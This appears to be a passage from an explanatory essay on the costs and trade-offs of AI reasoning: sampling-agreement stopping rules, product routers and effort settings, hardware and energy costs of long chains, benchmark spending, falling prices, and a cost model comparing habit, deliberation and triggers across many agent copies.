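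De Sabbata and colleagues generated four reasoning chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, and trained the model on them, repeating this for five rounds. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 63.5% with an average of 146 tokens, while a method that rewarded only correct answers scored 61.9% with 215. The difference in accuracy is within the margins of error, so the main benefit was using about a third fewer tokens. The models also saved more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, and it is unclear whether they would see similar savings.

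An agent can use agreement between its samples to decide when to stop sampling, and this needs no training. In the method Sethi tested, an agent samples two possible actions and takes that action if they match. Otherwise, it samples more, up to a limit of four or eight, until at least 75% agree. With a limit of eight, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 42 of 50 school mathematics problems (84%), using 3.6 runs on average. Always sampling eight times gave the same accuracy, while a single run solved 39 problems (78%).

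On a household navigation task, Sethi's method again had the same success rate as always sampling eight times, with 65% fewer runs. But a single run per step also had that success rate, 36.7%, with about a third as many runs as Sethi's method. The small model's ability limited all the samples, so comparing them did not raise the success rate.

Matching samples show that a model is consistent, but a habit can make it consistently wrong. If a model answers 9 to the base-7 sum 90% of the time, two samples will agree on 9 in 81% of cases, and the program will stop. In the study by Zhou, Rong and Lin, a similar rule that stopped a chain when its interim answers agreed reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

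### Routers and effort settings in current products

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the question, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour, which is an imperfect signal because a user who doesn't notice a mistake may be happy with a quick wrong answer.

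Many users disliked the change. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, and it brought back an earlier model, GPT-4o, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within days, according to Samaa TV, users could again choose for themselves, with options called Auto, Fast and Thinking.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason was to maximise choice, according to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a commercial reason: automatic switching had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred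 quick answers. More expensive plans kept automatic switching. In May 2026 OpenAI began making a newer fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

If people rarely select reasoning for themselves, the default largely determines how much a model deliberates. Like a router, a person choosing from a menu has to recognise a deceptive question before anyone has thought about it.

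Developers who build on these models get finer control. OpenAI's older reasoning models accept low, medium or high effort and always do some reasoning. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide for programmers, lists two more settings for GPT-5.6: "none", which turns reasoning off, and "max". Gema and colleagues could not turn reasoning off when they tested o3, so they could only compare different amounts of it.

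Anthropic has moved away from fixed token budgets for thinking. It recommends an effort setting instead for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, rejects requests that set a fixed budget for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether to think on each request based on the input's complexity, and the effort setting is only soft guidance. Anthropic expects Claude to think almost every time at high effort, which is the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At lower levels, Claude may skip thinking on simpler problems.

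In tests by Paglieri and colleagues, Llama couldn't reliably choose how much to think when prompted to do so. Newer models have overtaken that result, at least in being able to vary their thinking. Claude can also think between tool calls, which doesn't fit Sethi's claim that every known deployed agent uses the same amount of computation for each step. The documentation doesn't show how well Claude chooses how much to think, and a model that chooses by apparent complexity can still fail on a problem that only looks simple.

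Lower effort can also reduce how often an agent checks its surroundings. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, a guide to software that connects programs to language models, notes that Claude tends to make fewer tool calls at low effort and to act straight away. A developer who lowers the setting to save reasoning tokens could also remove a check the agent needs, as with the program that stopped checking the currency of its invoices.

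## What deliberation costs in time, energy and hardware

Developers usually lower a model's effort setting to save money or get answers sooner. The savings can be proportionally larger than the reduction in tokens, because each token in a long chain of reasoning uses more of the hardware than each token in a short answer.

### Why long reasoning is expensive

A language model first processes all the tokens of a question together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time. The engineering blog post *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move out of its memory each second, limits this second phase.

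The chip has to read the network's parameters from memory each time it runs the network. It can process thousands of tokens of a question with one read, but when it generates an answer, each read produces only one token per request. Providers therefore process many requests at once so that the requests share each read.

Memory limits how many requests can share a chip. For every token of text so far in a request, the chip stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. These results take up more memory as the model reasons, which leaves room for fewer requests.

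Suppose a chip has 200 gigabytes (GB) of memory and the network takes up half of it. Each token of text takes another 0.0001 GB. The chip can read its whole memory 25 times a second, rents for $3.60 an hour and draws 1,000 watts. The table uses these invented numbers to compare short-text and long-text requests.

| | Texts averaging 2,000 tokens | Texts averaging 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per request | 0.2 GB | 5 GB |
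| Requests at once | 500 | 20 |
| Tokens per second for each request | 25 | 25 |
| Tokens per second for the whole chip | 12,500 | 500 |
| Rent per million tokens | $0.08 | $2.00 |
| Energy per million tokens | 22 watt-hours | 556 watt-hours |

Each user sees the same speed in both cases, but a token in the long text costs 25 times as much to produce. A long chain is expensive because it has more tokens and each token ties up more memory. If the question is short and the stored results fill most of the memory in use, doubling the chain's length roughly quadruples its cost.

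Energy use rises in the same way. A 300-token answer in the first column uses about 0.007 watt-hours, and a 10,000-token chain in the second uses about 5.6, which is over 800 times as much energy for 33 times as many tokens. Electricity is still a small part of the bill. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 556 watt-hours costs about 6 cents, compared with $2.00 in rent.

Real ratios vary with the model and with how full the provider keeps its chips. Providers can also compress the stored results or move them to other memory, two of the savings listed in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

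Rereading their own history is a further expense for agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down coding agents' spending at list prices for the model Kimi K3. At low thinking effort, the text the agents wrote made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending. Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored, made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the spending. A written token therefore cost about 50 times as much as a cached one.

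At maximum effort, cached input rose to 37.6% of the spending, probably because an agent that does more on each task has a longer history to reread at every turn. A developer who counts only reasoning tokens would miss this part of the cost.

Fast memory also accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. AI chips used over 90% of the world's production of this memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and prices jumped in early 2026 because supply couldn't keep up. Manufacturers have adapted to the demand for long reasoning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

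### What extra spending buys

More thinking sometimes improves results greatly for little money. In one task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents had to fix a fault in a software library. Working from the original fault report, they succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. They also succeeded 99.6% of the time when the researchers rewrote the report in a more structured form, so a clearer description helped as much as more thinking. On three of the other four tasks, agents nearly always succeeded at every effort level, so extra effort could improve their success rate by almost nothing.

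*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run its model o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The clearest recent figures on spending come from unsolved mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, mostly from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

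A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none, including a slightly weaker one with the same budget. The run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest may be modest for an important open problem.

They also made further attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

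| | Fixed budget | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total spending | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Spending per conjecture solved | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

Spending eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions. Some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also warns against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark score, because the budgets and the agent's set-up varied.

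A pricing mistake allows a fairer comparison. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so the researchers used those of an older model that cost about half as much. As a result, attempts meant to stop at $300 continued to between $545 and $572. The extra spending produced one more solution, at $405, which the researchers left out of the official score. Including that solution, the run solved three conjectures for about $37,000, of which about $17,000 was spent beyond the $300 limit to get the third. The comparison is still imperfect, because the agent was pacing itself by the wrong budget.

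Almost all of the money went on failed attempts; the 14 successful ones cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the spending. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. An agent that could tell in advance which conjectures it could solve would save far more than one that reasoned a little more concisely. But Astra also failed at least once on three of the five conjectures it solved, so giving up after a single failure would sometimes be a mistake.

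By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those solutions can't be compared with the $10,000 figure, because OpenAI didn't work under the benchmark's limits.

On ordinary software tasks, a model's last gains in ability are the most expensive. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He calls the point where this hourly cost is lowest the model's "sweet spot". Beyond it, each extra dollar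 adds less to the length of task the model can do.

| Model | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | At its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Any | $120 at best |

At these rates, GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, or 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. A 1.5-hour task cost $525 with o3. Since o3 failed half the time, each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for an engineer. Ord cautions that METR's prices for OpenAI's models are only estimates and may be several times too high. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the shape of the curves doesn't depend on the exact prices.

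### Whether the cost is falling

Ord argues that reasoning models have created a lasting burden. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Training is a one-time expense, but each long chain of thought adds to the expense of running the model.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, roughly a ninefold drop. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold. That is equivalent to about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of five to ten.

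Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens used by the lowest posted prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On one benchmark of science questions, roughly half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending.

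These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A job that costs $10 this year may cost $1 or $2 next year. But a developer who always moves on to the hardest job the newest model can do may see the bill rise from $10 to between $30 and $180.

Part of that rise needn't mean that AI is becoming poor value. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models use more computation partly because they now take on larger tasks, and a week's work should cost more than an hour's. Ord's hourly rate accounts for task length, but it still seemed to rise as tasks got longer. He calls his evidence moderate because it comes from a single chart of a few models.

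The economist Louis Zhu is more doubtful that anyone can measure the price trend per task from public prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for each model's capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 59%. The whole fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The index did not fall in its last seven months.

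Zhu's three estimates of the yearly change in price per completed task range from a 38% fall to more than a doubling, and none is distinguishable from no change. This is mainly because Zhu's source counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so the index can't show whether a model's token use changed over time.

Zhu's result therefore doesn't refute the larger estimates. Emberson and Roodman, for example, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold each year since 2023. Epoch AI published the same rate in September 2026. That rate is based on the cheapest way to reach each level across all models and effort settings, and Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that provided it.

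There seems to be good evidence that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen a lot, but an agent may not get the full benefit unless its developer keeps switching to the cheapest model and that model is as good outside the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability. This matters for rigidity because a cheap model could match an expensive one on familiar questions and still do worse when the situation changes.

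Prices could also rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing capacity if trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts. It predicts that access to the most capable models would then become more expensive, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported in March 2026 that token prices were falling, but companies' total spending on AI was rising because people were using it more.

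### When the world moves during deliberation

Extra chips do little to speed up a single chain of thought, and newer chips help only partly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of chips. Memory latency, the wait before requested data starts to arrive, hasn't improved. More bandwidth lets a chip serve more requests, but latency increasingly limits how fast any one request can run.

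With special software, a single server running a very large model has produced up to 500 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 seconds and 10,000 take 20. The successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures took between 5 and 84 hours, but the delay did no harm because a conjecture doesn't change while the model works on it.

In other tasks, an answer can be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose changes that would invalidate the answer happen at random, once every m seconds on average. The chance that no such change has happened after t seconds is e^(−t/m). Suppose also that a quick answer takes 2 seconds and is right 80% of the time if nothing changes, while a careful one takes 20 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The table shows how often each is right when it arrives.

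| Average time between changes | Quick answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 77% | 68% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 92% |

An agent can run a fast process and a slow one together, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a belt moving at 0.4 metres a second. Its planner, a large network, takes half a second to choose what to grasp, and the cup moves 20 centimetres in that time. A small network can follow the chosen cup, because it adjusts the arm 200 times a second and the cup moves only 2 millimetres between adjustments.

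The fast controller reacts, so like any cached policy it can be rigid. If someone replaces the cup with a knife, the controller may follow the knife just as accurately until the planner gives it a new instruction. The controller needs a reconsideration trigger, such as a rule that stops it when the shape no longer matches the object the planner chose, because making it faster doesn't solve this problem.

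A robot's onboard computer also drains its battery. Suppose the battery holds 1,000 watt-hours and the motors draw 200 watts, so the robot can work for five hours. A 50-watt computer shortens this to four hours, and a 300-watt computer that can run a larger planner shortens it to two. The robot could use a remote computer instead, but every plan would arrive later, and none would arrive if the connection failed. If either the planner or the controller has to run remotely, it makes sense to move the planner and keep the controller on board.

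### Comparing habit, deliberation and a trigger

We can use invented prices to work out when an agent should rely on habit, when it should always deliberate, and when it should use a trigger to decide whether to deliberate. Suppose habit fails in 1 of 1,000 decisions. Deliberating costs $0.10 and prevents 80% of these failures. A trigger costs $0.001 per decision, catches 70% of the cases where habit would fail, and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

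Let p be the chance that habit fails, L the loss from a failure, c the price of deliberating and e the share of failures that deliberating prevents. Let a be the price of the trigger, r the share of bad cases it catches and f its rate of false alarms. The expected cost of each decision is then:

- Never deliberating: pL
- Always deliberating: c + (1 − e)pL
- Using the trigger: a + c[rp + f(1 − p)] + (1 − re)pL

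If a failure loses $50, the average cost per decision with the trigger is about $0.025. Running the trigger costs $0.001. It makes the agent deliberate in about 2.1% of decisions, which adds $0.002. It prevents 70% × 80% = 56% of the failures, and the remaining 44% add $0.022.

| Loss per failure | Never deliberate | Always deliberate | Use the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.05 | $0.11 | $0.025 |
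| $5,000 | $5.00 | $1.10 | $2.20 |

When a failure loses $50, deliberating prevents an average loss of only $0.04 per decision, so paying $0.10 to deliberate every time is wasteful. This price matters more than the rate of false alarms. The trigger would still be better than pure habit if it raised a false alarm in a quarter of good cases.

When a failure loses $5,000, the 30% of bad cases that the trigger misses add $1.50 per decision, far more than the $0.10 it would cost to deliberate every time. To match constant deliberation, the trigger would have to catch about 98% of bad cases. A designer could make it more sensitive and accept more false alarms. If it caught 99% of bad cases and raised false alarms in 20% of good ones, the total cost would be $1.06 per decision, slightly less than always deliberating.

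With the original numbers, habit is best if a failure costs less than about $5.50, the trigger is best if it costs between about $5.50 and $404, and constant deliberation is best if it costs more. These limits change with the other assumptions.

If waiting for the agent to deliberate does, for example, $1 of harm on top of the $0.10 for computation, the upper limit rises from $404 to about $4,480. When delay is harmful, the agent should therefore rely on a trigger even if mistakes are fairly expensive.

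Falling prices have the opposite effect. With a $50 loss, constant deliberation becomes the best choice once its price drops from 10 cents to about 1.3 cents. That would take about 15 months if the price fell fivefold a year, or about four years if it fell 40% a year, as Zhu estimates for tokens. How soon a designer should stop relying on triggers for decisions like these therefore depends on the disputed rate at which prices fall.

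The calculation also assumes that deliberating never spoils a good decision, but reasoning models sometimes abandon correct answers. With a $5,000 loss, constant deliberation loses its advantage over the trigger if it turns more than about 1 in 4,400 good decisions into failures. The problem is smaller for the trigger, which leaves 98% of good decisions alone. A designer should therefore measure how often deliberation makes decisions worse, even if this happens too rarely to affect an ordinary accuracy score.

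The hardest number to estimate is r, the share of bad cases that the trigger catches. A designer can estimate it only from failures somebody has noticed, and the trigger is most likely to miss the kinds nobody has thought of. If the trigger relies on the same judgement as the habit, as KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning did, r may be close to zero when the agent needs the trigger.

### Failures shared by many copies

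A person's bad habit affects that person's decisions, but a company may run thousands of copies of an agent that all have the same bad habit. A change that makes one copy fail can therefore make them all fail at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each make 100 decisions a day, an average of 1 decision in 1,000 fails, and each failure loses the company $50. If failures are independent, there are about 100 a day and the company loses about $5,000. Now suppose instead that a change makes every decision fail on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average loss is still $5,000 a day, but the company loses $5 million in a single day. A company with $1 million in reserve could survive the independent failures for as long as its income covered the losses, but losing $5 million at once would bankrupt it.

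The loss from each failure can also grow when many failures happen together. A person can free one delivery robot stuck at a closed gate in a few minutes. But if 1,000 robots drive to the same gate, they block the road, nobody is available to free them, and customers start cancelling orders. A failure that loses $50 on its own might then lose $500, which is enough to change the best choice in the cost model from the trigger to constant deliberation.

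Copies of a trigger also miss the same cases. If the copies failed independently, a trigger that catches 70% of bad cases would limit the damage on any given day. When they fail together, it may instead catch a change in every copy on seven occasions out of ten and in no copy on the other three. The average is the same, but the company has no protection on those three occasions.

To reduce this risk, the company could have 10 of the 1,000 copies deliberate about every decision and warn the rest when habit looks wrong. This adds $0.001 per decision on average, the same as the trigger. If the ten use the same network as the others, they may all overlook the same change, so it would be safer to run the ten on a different model, even a somewhat less capable one.
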